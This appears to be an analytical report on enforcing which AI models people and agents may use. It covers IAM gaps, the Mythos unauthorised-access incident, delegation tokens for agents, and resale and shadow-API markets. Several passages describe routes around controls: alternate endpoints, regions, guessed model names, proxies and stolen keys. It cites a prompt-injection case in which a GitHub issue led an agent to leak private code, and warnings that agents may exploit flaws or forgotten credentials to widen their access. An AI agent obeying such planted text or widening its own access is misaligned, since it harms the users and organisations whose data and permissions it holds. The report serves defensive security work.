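| Alias | An approved name leads to a different model or version | Compare the model and version behind each name with the approved list |
| Second region | The rule names one region and the request goes to another | Repeat the request in another region, and check the region in any error message |
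| Second invocation method | The rule covers one way of calling the model and misses another | Try every endpoint and key type, and search the log for `CreateInference` |
| Fine-tuned copy | The copy has its own resource name | List the account's customised models and call one |
| Direct provider account | An employee pays the provider directly | The cloud log is empty, so check network traffic and expense claims |

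Aliases are common in Microsoft Foundry. Its model router is a single deployment that passes each prompt to one of several models. Microsoft applies the approved list to the models a developer selects for the router, which closes the most obvious way around the list. A model's version can also change while its name stays the same. Turbot's *Azure > AI Foundry > Deployment > Model Version* advises companies that want to stay on one version to turn off automatic upgrades, because otherwise Azure will keep replacing it.

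On Bedrock, a policy that handles regions incorrectly can leave a forbidden model available or block a permitted one. Denying a model only in Northern Virginia leaves it available in Oregon, while an asterisk in the region field denies it in every region. An allow list can block permitted requests when they use inference profiles, which spread requests over several regions to handle more traffic. AWS's *Prerequisites for inference profiles* explains that the policy has to name both the profile and the model in every region that the profile uses. The refused request in Classmethod's example had gone to Ohio, a region that the company's SCP blocked. With a global profile, AWS chooses the region, so a company that has to keep its data in one part of the world may need to deny global routing.

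The second invocation method is easier to miss. Bedrock has two endpoints, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`, which run on the same engine and charge the same price for the same model but use different permission names. Calls through `bedrock-mantle` need `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference`, so denying `bedrock:InvokeModel` doesn't block them. In AWS's reference list for that endpoint, the resource is a project and the model appears only as an optional condition. The default denial still protects a role that has no `bedrock-mantle` permissions, but one of AWS's ready-made policies grants them for every project without limiting the model. An administrator who attaches that policy may give the role access to a model that the company thinks it has blocked.

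The company might not notice this from its logs. CloudTrail, AWS's record of activity in an account, includes calls through `bedrock-runtime` by default. For calls through `bedrock-mantle`, customers have to turn on logging and pay extra for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. Even then, existing alerts that search for the older service name will miss those calls. Once logging is on, each entry shows the user, time, network address, model and type of key, which is enough for an administrator to spot a forbidden call. Bedrock can also record prompts and answers, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* notes that this is off by default and works only for `bedrock-runtime`. AWS recommends `bedrock-runtime` for new applications, so a company that doesn't need `bedrock-mantle` can deny access to it.

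People can also access Bedrock with keys instead of its usual role-based sign-in. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a policy that stops people from creating or using long-lived keys, and AWS also lets companies limit how long such keys last.

Even a correctly written policy can fail. Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* quotes AWS's acknowledgement that it did not fully enforce certain SCPs on `bedrock-mantle` between 4 December 2025 and 26 January 2026. AWS has since fixed the fault and found no affected customers. The fault could be found only by sending a request that should have failed, not by reading the policy.

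Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so controlling fine-tuned copies is especially important. A block list that names only the original model doesn't match a fine-tuned copy with its own resource name. On Bedrock, an allow list that denies everything unlisted should block the copy if the list covers the endpoint being called. Google's policy doesn't cover models in a customer's own registry, so the customer has to control them with other permissions.

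These policies don't cover an employee who opens a personal account with a provider. The company can block the provider's addresses on its own network, but the employee can still use a phone. Training staff and giving them an approved model good enough that they don't want another may prevent more of this use than any technical control.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises the report. The group met in a private Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased models. It gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, apparently by guessing the model's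 online address from Anthropic's naming habits. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

The group's members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that they had access. The evidence about what they did with it is weaker. Bloomberg's source said they hadn't used the model for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), and the group described its motive as curiosity, but people in their position would probably say that whether or not it was true.

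Anthropic confirmed less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the problem from someone outside the company.

The access lasted at least two weeks. The group still had it when Bloomberg published, and the coverage that week gives no end date.

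The most likely missing control is a permission check for each model. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of the security company RunSafe, says in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users had reportedly just changed a model name. If so, the contractor's credentials were valid for some of Anthropic's models, and nothing checked whether they were valid for this one. Anthropic can't rely on keeping a name secret, because its models' names follow a pattern. Under default denial, with an allow list for each account, even a correct guess at the name would have produced an error, as the request to DeepSeek did in the contracts example.

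It is also possible that Anthropic meant the contractor to have access to Mythos, in which case the permission check would have passed. The contractor would then have needed to identify each person using its environment and limit where they could connect from. The Next Web describes the incident as partly a failure of the vendor's security, but the public reports don't establish which company's controls failed first.

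In either case, a daily list of every account that had called Mythos would have helped. At launch, only about 50 outside organisations were supposed to have the model, so a contractor missing from the approved list would have stood out on the first day. If the contractor was on the list, Anthropic would have had to notice unusual users or an unusual pattern of requests, which is harder.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, so somebody was bound to share it. A more careful permission check would have stopped an unapproved contractor, but not an approved engineer who let a friend use a work laptop. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That claim is weaker, because it is a guess and the group had help from an insider.

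### What IAM can't check

A company can use IAM to enforce almost any rule about its own accounts if it tests the rule and closes the other routes. It creates the roles, knows who holds them and can dismiss an employee who misuses one. Anthropic has much less control over a partner's staff. Its systems can verify that a request carries a partner's valid credentials, but Anthropic relies on the partner to make sure the right person is using them.

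IAM also can't detect the purpose of a request. If two engineers have the same role, AWS will allow the same request from both, even if one means to patch a flaw and the other to sell it.

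## Applying the rule to software agents

An agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next and then does it, for example by opening files, searching the web or calling another model. Suppose Maya asks an agent to compare 50 supplier contracts. The agent might send several hundred requests to models over an hour, mostly while Maya is doing something else, and it might start other agents to read contracts in parallel. If every agent in the company uses the same key, nobody can tell from the key whether a request comes from Maya's task, a colleague's task or an instruction hidden in a contract.

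### Giving the agent its own identity

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it log in as its user. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that people commonly give agents their passwords or run agents under their own accounts on a laptop. The agent then has all of the user's permissions, and its actions are recorded as the user's. A long-lived API key doesn't identify the agent either, and it usually gives access to the whole service. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

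An agent that logs in as Maya is impersonating her. With delegation, Maya gives the agent some of her permissions, and the credential identifies both her and the agent, so a gateway can check each separately.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar app reads flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. Under the proposal, Maya logs in to an identity provider, such as her employer's login service, and registers the agent there. She then signs a delegation token that refers to both her identity token and the agent's, and that can limit the task and set an expiry time. A service checks all three tokens before granting access.

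Ordinary software must be able to enforce those limits. South and colleagues consider a plain-language instruction, such as Maya telling the agent to use only the cheap model, too unreliable to be the only control, because a model can misread it and an attacker can try to override it. They suggest that a language model translate her instruction into a formal policy for her to correct and approve, but they left testing such translations to later work. A list of permitted models should be one of the easier policies to write, since each model has an identifier.

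### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a program that misused permissions it legitimately held. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

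A confused deputy is a program that uses its own broader permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output.

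Agents are easier to confuse than compilers because they may follow instructions in anything they read. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. Identra's *What is the confused deputy problem?* cites a May 2025 case documented by the security company Invariant Labs. An attacker posted a malicious issue (issues are normally bug reports) on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent that read it copied data from a private project into a proposed code change that anyone could see. The attacker didn't need a password because the agent already had permission to read the private project.

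### Finding the overlap

The safest general rule is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. Suppose Maya may call models A, B and C, the agent may call A and B, and the token for this task covers only A. The correct permission is the overlap:

{A, B, C} ∩ {A, B} ∩ {A} = {A}

The company's gateway holds a key that also works for model D, which only the security team may use. If the gateway checks only its own key, it grants all four models:

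| Model requested | Maya | Agent | Task token | Overlap rule | Gateway that checks only its own key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Allowed |
| C | Yes | No | No | Refused | Allowed |
| D | No | No | No | Refused | Allowed |

When the agent requests D, the gateway is a confused deputy, because it gives Maya a model she couldn't call herself. The requests for B and C give her no new access, since she could have called either model directly, but they still matter. The company may have kept C away from agents because C's developer stores prompts, or a hidden instruction may have sent the agent to do something only C can do.

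The gateway verifies the token's signature and expiry time, looks up which models Maya and the agent may call, and forwards the request only if both may call the requested model. South's later paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (OpenID Foundation, October 2025), notes that a gateway can exchange an agent's token for the plain API key that an older service expects. The provider then sees only the company's key, so the gateway must check permissions before the exchange.

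Permissions can also change during a task. If Maya moves to another team at noon, a token she signed at nine still lists model A. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority at each use against the same company record that governs human delegates. Removing Maya's permission from that record should then stop her agent too.

If the agent finds it needs B, it can ask Maya. South's OpenID paper recommends a standard that sends such requests to the user's phone while the agent carries on with other work. But NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. It makes more sense to include B in the original token if the task will probably need it, and to interrupt Maya only for expensive or sensitive calls.

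The rule is harder to apply when several people share an agent. In one of the OpenID paper's examples, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a chat channel and reveals salaries that other members aren't allowed to see. Limiting the agent to permissions that everyone in the channel shares would prevent this, but OAuth was designed for one user at a time, and the paper identified no standard method for handling a group. The limit could also make the agent useless when someone with few permissions joined.

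### Agents that start other agents

Maya's agent might give ten contracts to each of five sub-agents. No sub-agent should get more permission than the agent that started it, and most need less. South's OpenID paper describes two ways to narrow permissions each time an agent delegates work. In the first, the agent asks a central server to issue a more limited token for its sub-agent. The server can apply the company's policy and cancel the token later, but contacting the server takes time. The second uses token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass the restricted token to its sub-agent without contacting the server.

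Tokens of the second kind are hard to cancel. If each of the five sub-agents starts five more, there are 30 tokens besides Maya's original, and cancelling hers may not cancel the rest. The OpenID paper suggests limiting how many operations each token allows, which limits the damage if cancellation is delayed. At ten calls per token, those 30 would allow at most 300 calls after Maya tried to stop them.

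The agents also have to draw on a shared total. Otherwise an agent with 100 calls left could give five sub-agents 100 calls each. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving part of the total before issuing a single-use credential.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey published in November, explains that cryptography can stop a sub-agent from expanding its permissions, but a model may still be choosing those permissions. A careless agent could pass on all of its own permissions, and every token in the chain would be valid. The survey also describes VERA, a system that can cancel one link in a network of agents. If Maya and a colleague both use the same translation agent, cancelling Maya's link leaves the colleague's in place.

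### Tools, routers and fallbacks

An agent permitted to call only model A may use a summarising tool that calls model B internally. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. MCP covers whether an agent may use a tool, but when the OpenID Foundation published its paper, MCP had not fully standardised how the tool then gets access to other services. According to Identra, since June 2025 the protocol has prohibited tool servers from passing on the tokens they receive. This keeps Maya's token from spreading, but if the tool calls B with its maker's key, the request does not pass through the company's gateway.

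The company can review which models a tool uses before approving the tool. For tools that the company runs itself, it can send all model calls through the gateway, with a new token that names Maya, the agent and the tool.

Some tools should have more permission than their users. Anthropic's Claude Security lets customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without prompting the model directly, and a strict overlap rule would forbid that. Hardy's compiler also had a good reason to write to its statistics file. Such a tool needs its own permission for a fixed job, and its maker has to prevent users from making it do anything else.

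With automatic routing, the gateway should give the router a list of candidates from the overlap, because checking the router's name doesn't control which model it picks. In Maya's case the list contains only A, so the router can only pick A.

A fallback can also send a request to a model outside the overlap, as when Fable 5's safeguards pass a biology question to an Opus model. Whether to allow this depends on why the company restricted the agent. If the aim was to limit the agent's capabilities, a weaker fallback does little harm. If the company's lawyers approved only one developer's handling of data, a fallback to another developer's model breaks the rule, even if that model is weaker.

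### Tracing a call to a person

Many systems log an agent's call in the same way as a call by the user, as South's OpenID paper points out. Suppose a security officer finds that an agent called model D at three in the morning. To trace the call, the officer needs these records:

| Record | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|
| Person who delegated the task | Finds who authorised the work |
| Agent, and the particular running copy | Identifies the program that made the call |
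| Chain of parent agents | Shows how the permission reached that program |
| Task token and its limits | Shows what the person approved |
| Model requested and model that answered | Reveals a router or fallback |
| Gateway's decision and the policy in force | Separates a bad rule from a failure to enforce a good one |
| Provider's request ID | Matches the call to the provider's records |

The provider's records name only the company, so the request ID may be the only reliable way to match them to the gateway's records. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want logs to distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. If Maya's token covered using model A to compare contracts, she probably did not intend the call to model D.

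These logs would also give Maya's employer a detailed record of her working day. The OpenID paper suggests cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove it has permission without revealing its identity, but they are still difficult to fit into existing standards. An employer can reduce the intrusion by limiting who may read the logs and how long it keeps them.

### Standards for agent identity

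The OpenID paper concluded that existing standards work for one agent using several tools inside one organisation, but less well for tasks that last for days or chains of agents that cross company boundaries. A company could therefore already build most of what Maya needs.

NIST is working on practical guidance. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to delegate authority to agents and how to give an agent the least permission it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST had also asked about agent security in a separate request. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those that favoured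 unique credentials for agents, narrow permissions and very fast cancellation. Okta sells identity software, so it would benefit from such a standard.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens. In November, it was still planning its project to demonstrate agent identity in working systems. The project will begin with agents inside companies, where administrators have more control, and leave out agents from untrusted outsiders. That is a sensible place to start, but it will be of little help to a provider that receives requests from strangers' agents.

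### Whether a weaker model makes an agent safer

Restricting Maya's agent to a weaker model limits the skilled work it can do for an attacker. That matters for writing exploits, where Mythos 5 far outperformed Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests. But many harmful actions need hardly any skill. NIST warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets or codebases, and even a weak model can delete a folder if it has permission.

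A weaker model may also be easier to trick. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 malicious instructions hidden in documents, a strong model follows 10 and a weaker model follows 50. If each instruction is to email a confidential contract to a stranger, and both models can send email, the weaker model leaks five times as many contracts. Now suppose each instruction is to write a Firefox exploit, and the strong model succeeds 88.4% of the time and the weaker one 8.8%, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did. The strong model then produces about nine exploits and the weaker one about four, so the weaker model is safer in this case even though attackers trick it more often.

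Some evidence from 2026 suggests that a newer and more capable model can be harder to misuse. Anthropic's automated attacker completed far fewer hacking tasks through Fable 5 than through Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 had extra classifiers around it, so the result doesn't show that capability made the difference. The attacker also sent its requests directly, so the result may not apply to prompt injection, where the user is honest and the malicious text is in something the agent reads.

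A stronger model has its own risks. NIST warns that agents may exploit vulnerabilities or use forgotten credentials to gain more access, and a model with stronger hacking skills should be better at both. NIST's post doesn't compare strong and weak models, so we can't tell from it which risk is larger. A company could learn more by hiding harmless test instructions in its own documents, giving each model the same tools and permissions, and counting how often each one follows the instructions.

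Limiting what an agent can access protects more reliably than choosing a weaker model. South and colleagues argue that permissions on files and tools constrain an agent even after someone has tricked it. Maya's agent needs to read 50 contracts and write one report. Without access to email or the web, it would struggle to send those contracts to a stranger, whichever model it used.

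## Resale, shared accounts and stolen keys

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but a programmer in Shanghai can use it by paying a reseller in yuan. The request reaches Anthropic from the reseller's account, which has already passed Anthropic's checks. Anyone else a provider refuses to serve, including a person it banned for misuse, can try the same route.

### How people get in

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the resale trade in May 2026. A "transfer station" is a server outside China that forwards customers' requests to Anthropic from its own pool of accounts and sends back the answers. Customers pay through Alipay or WeChat, so they don't need a foreign bank card. Most operators run only one part of the business. Some open accounts in bulk, others sell phone numbers for sign-up checks, and small sellers buy access wholesale and offer it on shopping sites.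 If Anthropic closes one transfer station, its suppliers and customers can move to another.

Some accounts in the pool are false registrations made to collect the $5 of free credit Anthropic gives new API customers. Others are genuine subscriptions that resellers split among several people, because a flat-price $200 plan allows much more use than $200 buys through the API. Resellers also buy unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for students and companies. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, but Qian couldn't determine how many.

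Identity checks have made this trade harder but have not ended it. Drawing on informal conversations and desk research, Qian reports that middlemen recruit people in lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to pass the checks in person. As with stolen documents, tracing a misused account then leads to the wrong person. Criminals can also reuse the recruit's face and documents to open bank accounts.

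Someone with a stolen API key doesn't need an account and gets any trusted access the owner has, while the owner pays the bill. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on keys that leak through mobile apps and agent add-ons. It also mentions a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway program, that could expose the keys it manages. The provider can't cancel a stolen key until somebody notices the theft, and a company that spends heavily on AI may not notice a small increase in its bill.

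Disguising a location is also easy. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes services that route traffic through devices in other people's homes, such as TV boxes and routers, often without the owners' knowledge. Customers can choose the country and even the city, so their traffic looks to the provider like it comes from an ordinary household. A thief with a stolen password can appear to be in the victim's city, which makes a location-based alert less likely.

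Some people take model access from companies that have it legitimately. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) recalls working on an AI gateway where abusers first opened accounts in bulk to get the free credit and later exploited the company's support chatbot.

### What resold access costs

Qian found that transfer stations usually charged 70–90% less than Anthropic. Lenhard, writing for the security company Vectoral, tracked 49 of them in June, and the ten cheapest advertised median discounts of 94–98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which is about $60, or less than two cents per dollar of credit. (Lenhard's post gives 13 cents, apparently because it treats yuan as dollars.)

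Cheap accounts explain part of the discount. A reseller can also answer with a cheaper model than the customer chose, overstate how many tokens the customer used, or keep the prompts and answers and sell them, for example to companies that train models. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers make their real profit from these logs, but nobody has verified how common this is. A programmer who sends company code through a transfer station should assume that the operator can read all of it.

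Resellers in China barely hide their business. An occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building told reporters that six of its about 30 tenants sold access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Many customers want help with programming. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* quotes academics and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

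### The CISPA audit

A shadow API is an unofficial service that resells access to a provider's models without disclosing how it reaches them. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German centre for information security, tested whether such services deliver the models they advertise. They found the services through the code that scientists publish with their papers.

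Zhang and colleagues started with papers accepted in 2024 by two large AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects called language models through an API. In 21 of the 92, the code sent requests to a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, collected any new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They left out documented cloud services and aggregators that disclose their suppliers, such as OpenRouter.

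Researchers found 17 shadow APIs in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some providers don't sell access. Individuals who didn't disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They chose eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and called each through all three services, which makes 24 endpoints. They sent the same questions to the official APIs and ran each test three times. The science questions came from a mathematics competition and a set of PhD-level problems:

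| Service | Average accuracy lost on science (percentage points) | Average accuracy lost on medicine and law (percentage points) | Endpoints that matched a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.81 | 16.96 | 5 of 8 |
| E | 2.64 | 15.71 | 2 of 8 |
| H | 6.46 | 14.75 | 4 of 8 |

Some endpoints did much worse than the averages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three services. On the mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through service A than through the official API. Other endpoints did well, and service E's GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than the official version on the PhD-level problems, probably by chance.

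The last column comes from LLMmap, a fingerprint test that sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models (60 here). Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but gave answers unusually far from the official ones. GPT-5 through services A and E looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. DeepSeek's reasoning model through A and H looked like its non-reasoning version, which is cheaper to run.

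The 45.83% figure includes all 11 mismatches, but in four of them the endpoint matched a newer or stronger model. Two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. The other seven, or 29% of the 24 endpoints, matched a weaker or older model. Even a newer model can be a bad deal, since service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

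Some of the matches may also be wrong. The supposed GLM-4-9B endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in the mathematics competition, which is much closer than a small model should get. Perhaps the services sent only some requests to the small model, or added instructions that changed GPT-5's style. In a check on six endpoints with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the model was the one advertised and missed 5% of substitutions. Those rates suggest that false alarms can't explain most of the 11 mismatches, but the correctly labeled endpoints in the check didn't alter requests as a commercial reseller might.

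Even when a service supplies the right model, the answers can be bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services but failed the medical exam. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money.

The researchers note further limits. They tested only three of the 17 services they found, so the results don't extend to the other 14. They found all 17 through academic code, which may not represent the whole market. A reseller can change suppliers at any time. A good enough imitation could pass the tests, and official models may also change without notice. The audit can't show that a reseller meant to deceive anyone. It also didn't include Claude, and most of the prices at the three services were far above Lenhard's cheapest, so it provides little evidence about Claude sold at 95% off.

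### A second test with newer models

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They picked questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed, and asked each one five times. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst reseller answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly.

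With so few resellers, the difference between cheap and expensive ones could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy. Paying more is therefore a poor way to guarantee the right model.

A buyer can't rely on a single passed test either. When Wu and colleagues repeated their test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. One reseller that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet and sometimes answered correctly, which would make sense if it sent some requests to an older model. The test can also miss a reseller that substitutes another model only some of the time. In a simulation, replacing a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the smaller GPT-6 Luna raised a flag only 4% of the time.

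Three resellers also reported more than 4,400 tokens for a question that the official API counted as 36. The extra tokens may have come from hidden instructions or false accounting. Wu and colleagues could check both the extra tokens and the account balance at only one reseller, and it charged the customer for them. Four resellers returned requests to use a tool even though the customer had switched tools off. But the researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless coding requests.

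These tests covered resellers with English websites that took cards or PayPal, so a typical Chinese transfer station may be better or worse. Wu and colleagues also can't tell whether a bad answer came from a different model or from altered instructions.

The two audits show that people in blocked countries clearly do reach a provider's models, or the official and resold results wouldn't match as often as they do. But some of these people get a weaker model than they think, so the number of customers overstates how much restricted capability gets out. Substituting weaker models offers little protection against a determined attacker, who can test several resellers and keep the best. It does most harm to people who don't check, such as a safety researcher who measures how often "Gemini" obeys dangerous requests. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for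 harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67, so a paper based on the resold versions would have made Gemini look safer than it was.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using resellers to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, across Anthropic's API and cloud platforms, and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

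Spread evenly, that comes to surprisingly little traffic per account:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges

The agent that compared Maya's contracts could send that many in an hour or two. Anthropic didn't give overall dates, but over three months it would be about seven exchanges a day, fewer than many people have with a chatbot. A daily limit on each account would therefore have to be very low to make a difference:

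| Limit per account per day | Most that 24,000 accounts could send in a day | Time to reach 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 million | Less than a day |
| 100 | 2.4 million | About a week |
| 20 | 480,000 | About a month |
| 5 | 120,000 | More than four months |

A limit of 20 would make Claude useless to most programmers, while a reseller could get around it by opening more accounts.

The average number of exchanges per account varied between the companies. Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, or more than 3,400 each, so a limit would have slowed it more than the others. But even 3,400 exchanges over three months is only about 38 a day. The accounts may also have handled other customers' requests that Anthropic left out of the 16 million, which would make their total traffic higher.

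Anthropic found the networks by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Elsewhere, variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, though any one of those requests could have come from an ordinary data analyst.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in naming the three companies, which compete with it, but it described its evidence without publishing it. Qian doesn't dispute the account figures but thinks Anthropic and the White House misunderstand the networks. Qian says resellers built them for a large market of students, programmers and hobbyists, and AI companies are just some of the customers. If that is right, the networks would keep operating even if the three companies were stopped.

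### Bans and replacement accounts

Anthropic has been banning accounts much faster. It reported 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half. In the first half of 2026 the number rose to 11.4 million, according to 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures. These totals include every kind of violation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts belonged to resellers. The rise could come from more fraud, better detection, more users or all three.

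More of the bans may also be mistakes. Anthropic granted 1,700 of 52,000 appeals (3.3%) in the second half of 2025 and 42,000 of 398,000 (10.6%) in the first half of 2026. The successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans, but many people never appeal, so the real error rate could be much higher. An error rate of 2% would mean that 228,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong.

Replacing an account doesn't take long. Anthropic says a new account replaces each one it bans, and Qian writes that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours, though neither gives measurements. At least some replacements fail almost immediately. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of the bans, mentions a new account that lasted one minute.

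How much an account is used before it is banned matters more than the number of bans. Suppose a reseller pays $30 for an account, including somebody's identity check, and sells access at 10% of the official price. Even if the usage costs the reseller nothing, the account has to deliver $300 of usage at official prices before the reseller breaks even. The reseller loses money if the provider bans accounts after $50 of usage, but can easily afford replacements if the bans come after $5,000.

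Anthropic doesn't publish that figure, but its finances suggest that many violators keep their access for a long time. Customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate isn't limited to resale or to China. Anthropic also told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, which gives it a financial reason to delay enforcement despite the safety reason to act quickly.

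### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

Providers can look for accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address. This worked against DeepSeek's accounts, and it makes resellers pay for more cards and machines. It also flags families who share a card, students in the same computer room and employees whose company pays for everyone. The FBI advises businesses to block addresses in known residential proxy networks. A household with an infected TV box could then lose access to Claude without knowing why, so an extra check would be fairer than an automatic ban.

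A reseller's behaviour is harder to disguise, since its customers want particular answers in large numbers. But a scientist who asks a model the same question 10,000 times to measure its reliability produces a similar pattern, as does a shop that answers all its customers with one template. To detect the pattern, the provider also has to store and compare prompts, which conflicts with promises to store nothing. Automatic systems can also make baffling mistakes. 袁 describes a Chinese user who had prepared to be banned for where they lived, then lost an account they had held for more than a year because the system decided they were under 18.

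The physical security keys that OpenAI requires of individuals in its Daybreak programme also make it less convenient to share an account with strangers. But they don't protect an API key stolen from a program, because the program doesn't log in with the security key. For programs, short-lived tokens and a list of permitted network addresses work better. All these measures take some money and time to set up and can lock honest users out, which is reasonable for a penetration tester but excessive for someone who wants help with a recipe.

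Anthropic shares technical signs of these networks with other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities, and in some cases other companies confirmed what it had seen. Without sharing, a reseller banned by Anthropic can use the same cards and machines on Amazon's cloud. Sharing can also spread mistakes, so that a person wrongly banned by Anthropic is refused by OpenAI too. Providers could reduce this risk by treating a warning from another company as a reason to investigate, and by sending out a correction when an appeal succeeds.

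Authorised resellers are easier to control because they can lose their contracts. Anthropic's usage policy already covers people who reach Claude through them, as ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* notes. Anthropic could also require resellers to check their customers and label each customer's requests with a code unique to that customer, so that it can ban one customer without cutting off the rest. Small resellers would find this expensive and might drop small customers. Shadow API operators break the existing rules, so they would ignore this one too.

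Anthropic has tightened the checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. That makes sense, but it makes more work for the people Anthropic set out to help.

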